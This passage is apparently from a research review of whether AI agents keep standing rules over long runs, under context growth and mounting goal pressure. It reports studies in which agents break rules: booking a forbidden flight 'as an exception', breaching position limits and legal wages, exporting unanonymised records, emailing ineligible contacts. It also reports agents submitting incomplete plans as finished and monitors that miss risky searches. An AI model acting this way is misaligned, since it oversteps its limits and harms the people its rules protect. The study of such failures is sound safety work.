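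The experiments showed partial carry-over. In a simple navigation task, the best method kept about 80% of its success rate each time the distance doubled, and several others kept about half. Going from 10 to 300 is nearly five doublings, so keeping 80% per doubling leaves about a third of the original success rate. There is no obvious reason for rule adherence to decline at the same rate, but the figures show that a method can generalise fairly well over each doubling and still lose most of its performance over several.

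The theorem also requires short episodes to cover every state the agent will meet. Short scenarios might cover them all if the state of the office agent's job is just the date, the address and the rule, but they can't if it is the whole history. The two sides of the argument for failure disagree on this same point, and mathematics alone won't settle it.

A priority learned in short episodes may also hold later because the ability to use a long context comes largely from other training. *TrajLong* (2026) studies mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and final tuning, and finds that exercises built from agent runs improve results on both long-context tests and agent tasks. A rule-following disposition learned in short episodes could then use recall the model already has. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a different kind of task, where a small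 helper model was trained to predict the main model's next tokens on sequences of at most 8,000 tokens. In development tests, the main model accepted 4.70 predictions per block of 16 at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 5.02 beyond 64,000. The helper works from the main model's internal features, so it could use long-context ability it was never trained for, but it also had no competing goal.

Later training can damage a model's ability to find a distant rule. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on coding outcomes struggled or even got worse on long-context tasks outside the training set. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that could find a distant rule before a round of short episodes will still find it afterward.

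The last argument is that a general disposition need not depend on a sentence far back in the context. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes training on beneficial traits to produce a tendency that extends across tasks and environments, and reports meaningful generalisation. On a smaller scale, *PivotOPD* (2026) trained agents to recover from mistakes, such as picking up a tomato when the task calls for an egg. One run trained only a single turn of recovery, but the advantage lasted well beyond that turn. The argument is strongest for limits that developers train in directly, and weaker for the email rule, which exists only as text.

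### What each argument predicts

The arguments differ on which changes to a test should matter. The table applies to cases where the rule remains in the context and the agent reliably follows it in short runs.

| Change to the test | Training missed late situations | The model obeys only recent rules | The priority carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral padding before the conflict | Little change | More violations | Little change |
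| Repeated obstacles in a short context | More violations | Little change | Little change |
| Rule restated before a late conflict | Little change | Violations return to the short-run rate | Little change |
| Longer training episodes | Fewer violations in situations they include | Violations begin later in the run | Little change |

Real results will probably be messier. If length alone makes a context unfamiliar, padding will increase violations even when the model has no special preference for recent rules. If the persistence argument is right that rule adherence draws on general long-context skill, padding should reduce adherence less in models with better long-context training, even when their training on rules was the same. Refusals that need no written rule should decline even less. The argument from Slutzky and colleagues instead implies that violations should increase with the novelty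 of the work, so an agent on its three-hundredth familiar order should be less likely to break a rule than one on the tenth step of an unfamiliar job.

The most direct test would be to train copies of one model on episodes of different lengths, say 10, 30 and 100 steps, then test each copy with the same conflict placed at many depths. If short training causes late failures, violations should begin to rise later in copies trained on longer episodes. If they begin to rise at the same step in every copy, the cause is more likely something the copies share, such as the underlying model's difficulty with long contexts.

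## Does a rule lose force as it recedes in the context?

A rule can have less effect on an agent as it recedes in the context, even if its wording stays intact. To test this, an experimenter can lengthen a run with ordinary work and leave out deadlines, blocked routes and summaries. Most published tests found some decline, but its size varies greatly between models, and it is often unclear whether distance is the cause.

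In March and April 2026, Gamage ran one of the most detailed tests, with 4,416 trials on 12 models. In each trial, a model uses simulated tools to help an engineer investigate a failed cache connection. A turn is one user message plus everything the model does in reply. At turn 2, the user tells the model to read a policy file with eight rules, of which three are requirements and five are prohibitions. The user then asks for a few specific checks and, after turn 5, just tells the model to carry on. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed written summary of the incident, and a program checks that reply against all eight rules.

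The study has three arms. In one, the model has only three basic tools. Another adds descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The third replaces those with 20 neutral descriptions, and only two models ran in it. Mistral Large 3 had the clearest decline. These are its compliance rates with the basic tools, from 30 trials at each depth:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
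|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No markdown headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage's main result is only about the ban on bullet points, where compliance fell from 73% to 33% while compliance with required actions stayed at 100%. Compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, but more slowly, and compliance with the other three prohibitions mostly held.

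Gamage has rule-by-rule data for only three other models. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%. Nemotron 120B showed no steady trend. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in just 2 of 363 trials, and nobody knows why it broke so few. For the remaining eight models, the data show only whether a reply broke any rule. Between turns 5 and 25, the share of replies that did so rose from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 23% to 70% for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4.1 had no steady trend. GPT-4o already broke at least one rule in every trial at turn 5, so its share could not rise.

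### Length, distance and attention

Gamage attributes the failures to attention, the process by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Every added token would then compete with the policy file for weight. A regression on 4,004 trials seems to support this, because the number of tokens predicted failure and the number of turns did not.

The results with neutral tool descriptions are evidence against length as the cause. These descriptions were somewhat longer than the cloud-computing ones, but they did only 38% as much harm in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B. The token count in the regression may therefore partly reflect the presence of the cloud-computing tools, which account for much of the variation in length. Mistral Large 3 was not tested with the neutral descriptions. At turn 16, it avoided bullet points in 43% of trials with the cloud-computing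 tools and 33% without them, so the 10,000 extra tokens did no visible harm at that turn.

Tool descriptions are also a poor test of distance. Agent software usually places them before the conversation, so adding them lengthens the context without moving the policy file further from the final request. Only extra turns increase that distance, and they change other things too. By turn 25 the model has more findings to summarise, so its report may be longer and have more places for a bullet point. Gamage did not adjust for report length. A model that used bullet points at turn 10 can also copy its own example at turn 16.

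Commercial services don't reveal attention weights, so Gamage could not measure them. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which the experimenters increased a small model's attention to its instructions. They told Qwen2.5-0.5B to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. With the added attention, the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. In eight-turn conversations with a slightly larger model, the share that stayed in French throughout rose from 78% to between 84% and 91%, a difference too small to confirm with 32 conversations per condition. These experiments make Gamage's explanation plausible because they show that extra attention to an instruction can make small models follow it more reliably, but they don't show that attention caused the decline in Mistral Large 3.

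Even direct measurements can be hard to interpret. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines what happens inside a model told not to say a particular word. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it also did so in 93% of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures.

### Prohibitions and required actions

Most security rules are prohibitions, so it would matter a lot if prohibitions weakened with distance and requirements did not. Gamage suggests this might happen because a model that begins every reply with "STATUS:" has a recent example of doing so in its context, while avoiding a bullet point leaves no such example. The experiment can't separate this effect from attention. Neither explains why Qwen 3.5 included the required audit tag in fewer than half of its replies at every depth.

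In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. Mittal gave three models a writing task with a formatting rule, then added an unrelated task to the same prompt. Adding one arithmetic problem reduced compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 percentage points in DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 in each of the other two models. Compliance with rules against particular words did not fall. The study used only six prompts per type of rule, and it didn't test long runs, since each trial was a single prompt and reply.

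The two studies agree better if the rules are sorted by where they apply in a reply, rather than into prohibitions and requirements. Gamage's audit tag and Mittal's closing phrase both belong at the end. Habit may also matter, since a model writing an incident report is far more inclined to use bullet points than to stop using "STATUS:" once it has started. The evidence doesn't support a general law that prohibitions decay and requirements persist.

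Rules about bullet points are also very different from rules about confidential data. Gamage chose arbitrary formatting rules so that a program could check them and safety training would not have taught them. Avoiding rules taught in safety training makes the results less informative about a trained priority, because a model that has learned to put security rules first might not treat a formatting rule as a security rule. Gamage names a test with real security rules as the next step.

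The source of the rules may also have mattered. Gamage discusses them as standing instructions, but the models read them from a file. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), 12 open models broke the same rules more often when they found them in their working environment than when the user stated them. The office agent's email rule comes from its employer's instructions, so it might hold better than Gamage's rules did.

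### Fifty turns with one rule

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite follow rules over longer conversations. It contains 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, with rules drawn from 1,446 instructions extracted from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns". A simulated user asks everyday questions, and another model judges whether each reply follows every rule in force.

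When the user gave one rule at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. The abstract's figure of "over 11%" appears to describe the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When the user gave three rules together at the start, average accuracy fell by 38%. When the user added three rules one at a time, it fell by 63%, but that figure overstates any weakening because replies had to satisfy one rule at turn 1 and three at turn 50.

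The most useful evidence on distance comes from a condition in which the user replaced the rule every ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its first-turn level at each replacement, even at turn 41, so a long context doesn't seem to be the whole problem. Whatever weakens a rule seems to build up after the user states it. It could be distance or the model's own replies since then. Accuracy also tended to fall faster after a replacement than after the first turn, which suggests that context length does some harm as well.

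When a conversation outgrew a model's context limit, the software kept only the most recent text. For models with short limits, the rule itself may have been cut, which would explain part of the decline. Training can also flatten the decline on this benchmark, which is relevant to carry-over. The conversations involved no tools, and models gained nothing by breaking a rule.

### Recent models with little decline

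Some 2026 results show much less decline. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user states a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asks related questions that invite the model to break it. The share of replies that both answered the question and kept the rule was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10 points, so the other six models improved slightly on average. However, twelve turns is short, and the models differed widely. DeepSeek-v4-Flash never failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 62.4% of the time.

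Shen and colleagues found a clear decline in rule adherence in models of the same generation, using histories of only about 6,000 tokens. In their tests, a user sets a rule for a task, such as that the agent must ask before deleting any email, then talks about other things before telling the agent to resume. GPT-5.5 finished the task by breaking the rule 12.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen-3.6 did so between 8.9% and 9.7% of the time. When the user restated the rule on resuming, the rates for those four were between 0.2% and 2.9%.

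Six thousand tokens is a tiny fraction of what these models can read, so distance alone is an unlikely explanation. A better one may be that the rule went unused. In Zhu and Yuan's conversations, the rule applies to every reply, so the model keeps refreshing it by following it. The rule in Shen and colleagues' conversations is irrelevant for dozens of turns, and the agent then has to recognise that an old condition still governs a new request. The office agent is closer to the second case, because it may go 200 steps without any reason to email a supplier.

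### Remembering a rule without applying it

Zhu and Yuan also checked whether a model that broke a rule had forgotten it. They copied the conversation at the test point and, in the copy, asked the model to state the rule. It could do so in 88.6% of failures. Under the earlier distinction between text and disposition, most of these were failures of disposition. That conclusion needs some care, because asking about the rule prompts the model to look for it in a way that an ordinary request does not.

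Mouseli and Moayedi study the same gap in an agent with tools. Their rule against touching locked files always stays in the context, but the agent is sometimes told that a file's lock has changed without being told its new state. No agent in the main experiments broke the rule before the first such change. After that, the violation rate rose with each turn for agents that acted without written reasoning, but stayed low for agents that reasoned before each action. In sixteen-turn episodes, reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 28.5% to between 1.7% and 4.8%, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning stayed in the context.

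Later turns also bring more lock changes to track, so the results for files whose locks had never changed are more informative. In the eight-turn episodes, Qwen3-8B without reasoning broke the rule in 12.8% of its attempts on such files, although it could identify which of them were locked almost perfectly. With reasoning, the rate fell to 0.4% or less.

Mouseli and Moayedi then took 400 saved situations and placed a correct table of locks directly before the agent's next action. This reduced violations from 49% of attempts to 32%, while the agent's own reasoning reduced them to 6%. Having the correct facts nearby helped, but the agent also had to work out what they meant for its next action. Many current agents reason before they act, so results from models that answer directly probably overstate the problem for these agents. Both models tested were small, with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

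### Beyond 100,000 tokens

If nothing has been compacted, the office agent's rule is about 125,000 tokens back at step 250, while Gamage's longest contexts held roughly 35,000 tokens. No published test appears to place a stated rule more than 100,000 tokens before the point of conflict and keep all the text in between. Cost is one likely reason. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which studies rules that summaries drop, reports that a single experiment with 220,000-token contexts cost about $800, even with GPT-5.4-mini, a relatively small model.

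In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested a related ability, fact recall, by asking models about an invented encyclopedia of up to 512,000 tokens. Recall stayed near perfect up to somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens and then fell sharply, so a rule 125,000 tokens back may be near the limit of what some models reliably recall. But Eliav's separate experiment on following instructions varied the number of rules, not how far back they were.

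The other tests examine whether models refuse harmful requests, which they are trained to do without a rule in the context. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that 15 models handled openly harmful requests safely 100% of the time without padding and 95% of the time on average at 64,000 tokens.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had tools for carrying out the requests, in contexts of up to 200,000 tokens. They lengthened the contexts with random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. With random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, or to half its original level according to the main text. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

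It is hard to interpret either change as a change in safety, because at 200,000 tokens GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks had also halved and Grok 4 Fast's had dropped to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals were unrelated to safety training. Their clearest result on distance is about the models' ability to do the tasks. For the two models they compared, padding between the task description and its execution lowered performance more than the same padding placed before the description.

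### Restating the rule

Gamage recommends repeating a rule periodically as it recedes in the context, and the abstract describes this as restoring compliance, but the study never tested it. The suggested intervals, up to 10 turns for Mistral Large 3 and 7 for Qwen 3.5, are also too long. They come from the depth at which compliance with the bullet-point rule falls to 50%, so the model would already be breaking the rule about half the time before each reminder.

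Shen and colleagues measured the effect of restating a rule. The table shows their results for Qwen3.5-4B when it resumed a task after a long history. Of the models they tested, it was the weakest at recovering an old rule.

| What the model had when it resumed the task | Finished, keeping the rule | Finished, breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original rule, far back | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| A general reminder | 50.5% | 28.0% |
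| Old messages found by keyword search | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| The specific rule, restored automatically | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| The specific rule, restated by the user | 82.5% | 2.5% |

A general reminder barely helped, perhaps because the model still had to work out which earlier instruction it referred to. Restoring the specific rule removed most of the violations and helped the model finish more tasks. An automatic version of this extracts each rule when the user first states it, stores it outside the context with a note of when it applies, and inserts it when a matching task arrives. Shen and colleagues combine this with a program that checks actions before they take effect. With both, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in their tests.

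Mittal's results look more favourable to general reminders. Compliance rose from 67–88% to 90–100% when the prompt labelled the rule as important and ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above". But the new prompt also left out the original writing task, so the increase can't be attributed to the reminder alone. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares the two kinds of reminder for models playing a character. Repeating the full description worked modestly better than a general prompt to stay in character, though the evidence for a difference was tentative.

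If the software restated the office agent's email rule in a 30-token reminder every ten steps, the reminders would add about 900 tokens to a job of 150,000. The rule would never be much more than 5,000 tokens back, a distance that the agent's ten-step training scenarios covered. However, the measured benefits come from restating a rule at the moment it was needed, and none of these studies tested a fixed schedule of reminders over hundreds of steps. An agent might ignore the thirtieth identical reminder. Reminders also don't relieve the pressure that has built up by step 250.

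## Does pressure that builds over many steps wear a rule down?

Goal pressure can arrive suddenly or build up over many steps. It is sudden if the office agent learns at step 8 that the schedule is due in five minutes. It builds up if the user makes four requests and purchasing leaves two messages unanswered by step 250. If the agent then emails the supplier, the accumulated pressure may be the reason. But the agent may have reacted only to the current deadlock, and might have done the same if it had faced that deadlock at step 8.

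If only present pressure matters, the violation rate at the $k$-th conflict point depends on the pressure at that point, $h_k = f(p_k)$, and falls again as soon as the pressure eases. If pressure wears a rule down, the rate also depends on earlier pressure, $h_k = f(p_1, \dots, p_k)$, and an agent is more likely to break the rule in the same conflict after a history of obstacles and complaints than after calm work. The cleanest test would compare runs of equal length that end in the same conflict, half with a calm history and half with a pressured one. No published experiment appears to do exactly that, though several vary part of this setup.

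### The trading simulation

Arike and colleagues tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in a simulated investment fund that several later studies build on. The standing instructions set either low emissions or high profit as the goal. The fast-growing stocks were also the heavy emitters, so an agent couldn't pursue both.

For 30 simulated quarters, the agent bought and sold stocks while receiving messages that favored the rival goal. It read about competitors doing better and got complaints from investors and staff. Once it had started to drift, it also saw articles praising the new direction. Employees sent it unrelated questions as a distraction. No message told it to change its goal.

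The weak instructions only stated the goal. The strong instructions called it the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other goal completely. With the weak instructions, all four models drifted, with cumulative drift scores between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. The strong instructions nearly eliminated the drift.

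A cumulative score can rise for a long time after an agent's behaviour has stopped changing. Suppose an agent with the same budget every quarter follows its goal for five quarters and then abandons it for good. Against a perfect baseline, its score is 0.5 after ten quarters and 0.83 after thirty, although it has behaved the same way since quarter 6. The highest scores in the study suggest early failure, because a score of 0.93 means that at most 7% of the money, or about two quarters' worth out of 30, went towards the assigned goal.

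This kind of pressure also affects newer models much less. Nearly all the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested kept to a strongly worded goal for 30 quarters.

Arike and colleagues found more drift when the agent had to switch goals. In this version its lasting goal was low emissions, but it first had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then pursue the emissions goal without a reminder. The researchers set the length of the profit phase, up to 64 quarters, and scored the ten quarters after it. Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, some of which had profit phases of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens.

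Agents also failed by leaving things as they were. To measure this, the researchers compared $\psi_e$, the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that suited the profit phase, with $\psi_b$, the same share in a baseline run:

$$\text{drift through inaction} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

The score for failing to sell existing holdings was consistently higher than the score for purchases. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, put its new money into low-emission companies but increasingly failed to sell its existing shares in heavy emitters, even though its instructions required it to.

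The agent was obeying its instructions throughout the profit phase, so the effect of lengthening that phase doesn't show that pressure wears a goal down. A longer phase gave the agent a longer record of doing something else, which it then had to break with. Two follow-up tests fit this explanation. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, drift was much lower in almost every case, so length alone explains little of the drift. When they kept the user messages but replaced the agent's past replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. They call this only suggestive evidence that models copy their own earlier output, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

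### Rules that go against a model's values

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 programming requests per run, in random order. The agent could break the same rule in every request. The rule favoured one value over another. One version told the agent to write passwords directly into the code, which makes testing easier but is insecure. Another version forbade this.

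The pressure came from comments in the code, and no user argued against the rule. The comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about legal penalties, and the experimenters drew them at random from a pool ranked by severity. They tested three models on three pairs of values (convenience against security, efficiency against security, and usefulness of data against privacy), with ten runs per condition.

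GPT-5 mini showed one of the clearest rises in violations. It had instructions to save time by relying on a stored login, while the comments favored checking the user's credentials before each sensitive operation. A second model, which looked for deliberate violations, found none at the start and violations in all ten runs by step 9. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both broke the password rule more often as the run went on. There was little drift when the rule required security and the comments favored speed or convenience.

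In the privacy tests, by contrast, Grok Code Fast 1's only deliberate violations went against privacy. Comments about data quality led it to export personal records without anonymising them.

These curves come much closer to the violation rate per conflict point than the trading scores do, but they show the share of all runs that break the rule at each request, and so also count runs that have broken it before. Suppose the chance of a first violation, $h_k$, is 25% at every request, and an agent that has broken the rule once keeps breaking it. Then 25% of runs violate the rule at the first request and 92% at the ninth.

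GPT-5 mini had no violations in ten runs at the start and violations in all ten by the ninth request. If its chance of a first violation were the same at every request, the probability of this result would be at most about 2%, so that chance probably rose. The evidence is weaker than it would be from a single curve, because this is one of the most striking of the 36 curves the experiment produced.

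The asymmetry suggests that short training scenarios may fail to teach a model to put stated rules first. A model that had fully learned this would keep a rule whatever its subject, but GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 kept rules that agreed with their apparent values and gave up rules that opposed them. If the rule in a training scenario protects private data, a model that obeys rules and a model that values privacy act the same and get the same score. Training mostly on rules that match a model's values may therefore strengthen those values but leave its general tendency to put rules first weak.

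If so, trained priorities should last longest where the rule and the model's values agree, as with keeping client records confidential, and be most fragile where the rule looks arbitrary or harmful. The office agent's email rule is somewhere in between, because it protects confidentiality but gets in the way of being helpful, which developers also train. Arike and colleagues noticed that their agents responded most to messages that appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for instance by describing a pension fund's needs, and less to blunt demands.

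Some of the violations in the coding study are also defensible. The most severe privacy comment stated that auditors had found a critical problem and that exports of raw records must stop immediately. An agent that believed this could reasonably conclude that its instructions were out of date.

### Sudden failure when the target becomes impossible

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) has the best control for the passage of time. Its agents worked for 30 periods and remembered earlier ones. In one simulation, the agent managed a portfolio and had to keep a risky asset below a fixed limit. In another, it set wages and had to pay at least the legal minimum of 2,320 yuan. The performance target became harder every ten periods, until the agent could not meet it legally. In the last ten periods of the wage simulation, the cost target was 2,200 yuan. In the control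 runs, the target stayed at its first level.

None of the eight models broke either rule in the control runs, so thirty periods of work and memory did not visibly weaken compliance by themselves. In the runs with rising targets, the models also complied for the first ten periods of the portfolio simulation and the first twenty of the wage simulation. The table shows how often they broke the rules after that.

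| Model | Portfolio, periods 11–20 | Portfolio, periods 21–30 | Wages, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 97% | 67% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 93% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 77% | 70% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 45% | 0% |

In the portfolio simulation, seven of the eight models went from full compliance to a violation rate of at least 90% as soon as the target became impossible. Ten more periods under an even higher target made little difference on average. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance appears to have declined gradually. The violation rates count only periods in which the agent acted, so declining to trade doesn't lower them.

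Ling and colleagues conclude that sustained pressure causes violations. Their control supports only the narrower claim that raising the target causes them, because no run set an impossible target in the first period. Their separate test of one-off decisions, with no memory, partly tests whether pressure has to build up, but the results are mixed. Given only a return target, two models exceeded the position limit in 92% and 94% of one-off decisions, so they needed no build-up. GPT-5.4 broke a rule in only 0.3% of its one-off portfolio decisions, but in every trade after the target rose in the long runs. Either the ten earlier periods caused this difference, or the target in the long runs was harder to meet.

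When a user openly asked them to breach the position limit, none of the eight models complied. A training scenario built around explicit requests would therefore have shown perfect behaviour and would not have revealed the failure that a performance target produced.

Other studies disagree about whether gradual pressure works better than sudden pressure. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports that Gemini Flash-Lite, under pressure from a prompt, fell short on its constraints in 42% of runs at turn 1, 79% at turn 2 and 87% at turn 5. Most of the increase came between turns 1 and 2, and the model could still recall its constraints. GPT-5.4's rate never exceeded 21%.

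*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes the opposite pattern in mental-health chats. In pilot tests, models tended to refuse an extreme request at the start but cross boundaries later if the simulated user escalated slowly. The main study then used gradual escalation in every conversation, so it has no conversations with sudden escalation for comparison.

### An office agent under a persistent manager

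Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested an agent whose job closely resembles the running example. At a fictional Hong Kong investment firm, the agent had to email quarterly updates only to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In the main version, 14 of 415 contacts qualified. A manager kept complaining that the number was too low but never gave permission to contact anyone else.

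After three such messages, the agent contacted ineligible people in 2 of 15 runs, and after six, in 4 of 15. Voroshilov concludes that the length of the escalation was not the main cause of breaches. If every message carried the same risk, the rate after three messages would imply breaches in about 3.7 of 15 runs after six, almost exactly what was observed. But with so few runs, a moderate rise or fall in the risk per message would be impossible to detect.

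The agent's searches changed much more than its emails. In all 15 runs with six messages, it made at least one search that dropped a condition for eligibility, and some of these searches returned more than 200 ineligible people. It then usually decided against writing to them. Looking people up broke no rule about whom to contact, but a monitor that recorded only sent emails would have missed how close the agent had come. (Pressure did far more damage when the instructions left the conditions out: the same six messages then led to breaches in 13 of 15 runs.)

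### Blocked routes and the push to finish

A task can also create pressure without a manager, when no permitted action would complete it. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) and *Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) study this kind of pressure. Their main results tables contain identical figures, so the two papers report one experiment. The researchers adapted three sets of agent tasks, added a medical scenario, and imposed rules that clashed with the user's request. In one case, a traveller urgently has to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m., but the rules forbid flying.

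Under high pressure, GPT-4o's average adherence to its constraints fell from 71% to 55%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 69% to 47%. GPT-4o's task success rose from 61% to 69%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell. The researchers interpret GPT-4o's change as sacrificing safety for results. That is plausible, but their measure of task success also counts well-explained refusals of impossible tasks.

Jiang and Tang also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because capable models construct better excuses. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave its own transcripts the highest score for such excuses. But Llama-3-70B made more excuses than both Qwen models, and its adherence fell the least of the five models, by 3 percentage points. When GPT-4o was asked to check its own plan, its adherence fell by 18 points instead of 17, a difference too small to show that reflection does harm.

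The Tokyo case shows how an agent can break a rule late in a run even if the earlier steps did not weaken its adherence. The agent starts with trains and finds that the fastest arrives five hours late. It tries alternatives, confirms that nothing permitted will work, and then books a flight "as an exception". When the task is run without the urgency, the agent reports that no permitted route exists. In the urgent run, the task and the rule conflict only once the agent finds that no permitted option works, so the late violation may have come at the first real conflict.

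Before the main experiment, the researchers extended travel-planning tasks from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50, and in a separate variant made the tools unreliable. Both changes reduced adherence. But longer tasks gave the agents more chances to make mistakes, and the researchers report overall pass rates instead of a rate for each step. The main adherence score is an average over the whole run, so it can't show whether violations became more frequent as the run went on.

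*Agentic Pressure* adds a formula for how pressure might grow:

$$P_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{W_t}{r_t}\,M_t\right)$$

Here $W_t$ is the work still needed, $r_t$ the remaining steps or other resources, $M_t$ a multiplier for urgent messages, and $\sigma$ the model's sensitivity. If compliance is certain to fail and a violation is certain to succeed, the agent breaks the rule once $P_t$ exceeds the weight it gives to safety. Jiang and colleagues describe the formula as conceptual and don't fit it to data. The formula would explain the sudden jumps in the portfolio simulation, but many other threshold models would too.

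Under the formula, pressure depends on the work and steps that remain, regardless of how many steps have passed. An agent missing one date with two steps left is under more pressure than one missing the same date with 50 steps left. If the formula is right, an agent can be under more pressure at the end of a ten-step training scenario than at step 250 of a 300-step job.

Developers may add to the pressure by encouraging agents not to give up. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on long tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented constraint. Greater persistence doubled the violation rate, from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate stayed high when the user was silent, agreed with everything or expressed trust. It returned to roughly its original level only when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next, which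 few users would do on a 300-step job.

### A signal inside the model

In *Polished but Unresolved*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of pressure in a model's internal activity. They studied travel planning with Qwen3-14B, which often submitted plans that looked complete but failed some of the user's requirements. They call the internal state behind such submissions "late-stage pressure".

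To detect it, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just as it begins its next action. The probe learned to distinguish premature submissions from sound ones and from moments when the agent was still making progress. Given one premature submission and one example of either other kind, it ranked the premature one higher about 92% of the time.

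Chen and colleagues then shifted the model's internal state while it was choosing what to do, by subtracting the average difference between its states at premature and sound submissions. At risky moments, the agent kept working in 38% of cases, up from 28%, and its average plan score rose from 0.21 to 0.25. Adding the difference instead lowered the plan score to 0.17 but barely changed how often the agent kept working. The state therefore seems to influence the quality of the work, although they don't claim that it is the only or a sufficient cause of premature submissions.

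Changing the context worked much better. When the context listed the unmet requirements and linked each one to a next action, the agent kept working in 87% of risky cases. This fits the evidence that restating a specific rule when the agent needs it helps more than a general reminder.

The study shows very little about wear over time. "Late-stage" here means close to submission, and the runs averaged fewer than five turns before the researchers added their remedy. They also didn't vary deadlines or complaints, so the probe may be detecting a mistaken belief that the plan is finished. The failures also differ, because the travel agent stops before meeting all its requirements, while the office agent would break its rule to finish.

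### From tens of steps to hundreds

The clearest estimates of the lapse rate at each step among agents that have not yet lapsed come from a task without a rule. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* used a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent could take one reward immediately or wait 20 steps for two. Across 84,540 runs, about 6% of agents took the reward at the first step, and the rate over the remaining steps averaged below 1%. Some models had a nearly constant rate, some failed mainly at the start, and two had a second peak late in the run. Agents that failed late cited fatigue more often, but the researchers think the models were probably reproducing how people talk about waiting rather than actually tiring.

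If rule-breaking varies between models in the same way, an average over several models will be a poor guide to any one of them. A 20-step test could also miss a peak at step 150.

An agent that does well over 30 steps could still fail often over 300. Menon and colleagues ran each model ten times for 30 quarters, which gives about 300 chances to drift. If a model never drifted, the rule of three would put its drift rate below about 1% per quarter with 95% confidence, assuming the rate is constant. At 1%, an agent would break its rule at least once in 95% of runs with 300 conflict points.

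Bad results from short tests are easier to extend to long runs than good ones. An agent that breaks its rule as soon as a target becomes impossible can fail in a short run, and a longer job gives it more chances to encounter an impossible target. For such agents, a short test with severe pressure may be more informative than a long test with mild pressure.

The number of steps may also be the wrong measure of accumulated pressure. The trading agents faced hostile news and complaints throughout their 30 quarters, while the office agent has had four requests and two unanswered messages in 250 steps. The shorter experiment may therefore contain more pressure than the longer job. But the experiment has no long stretches of routine work between complaints, and nobody has tested whether the effect of a complaint fades over 50 quiet steps.

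## Does an agent's own earlier conduct change how it treats a rule?

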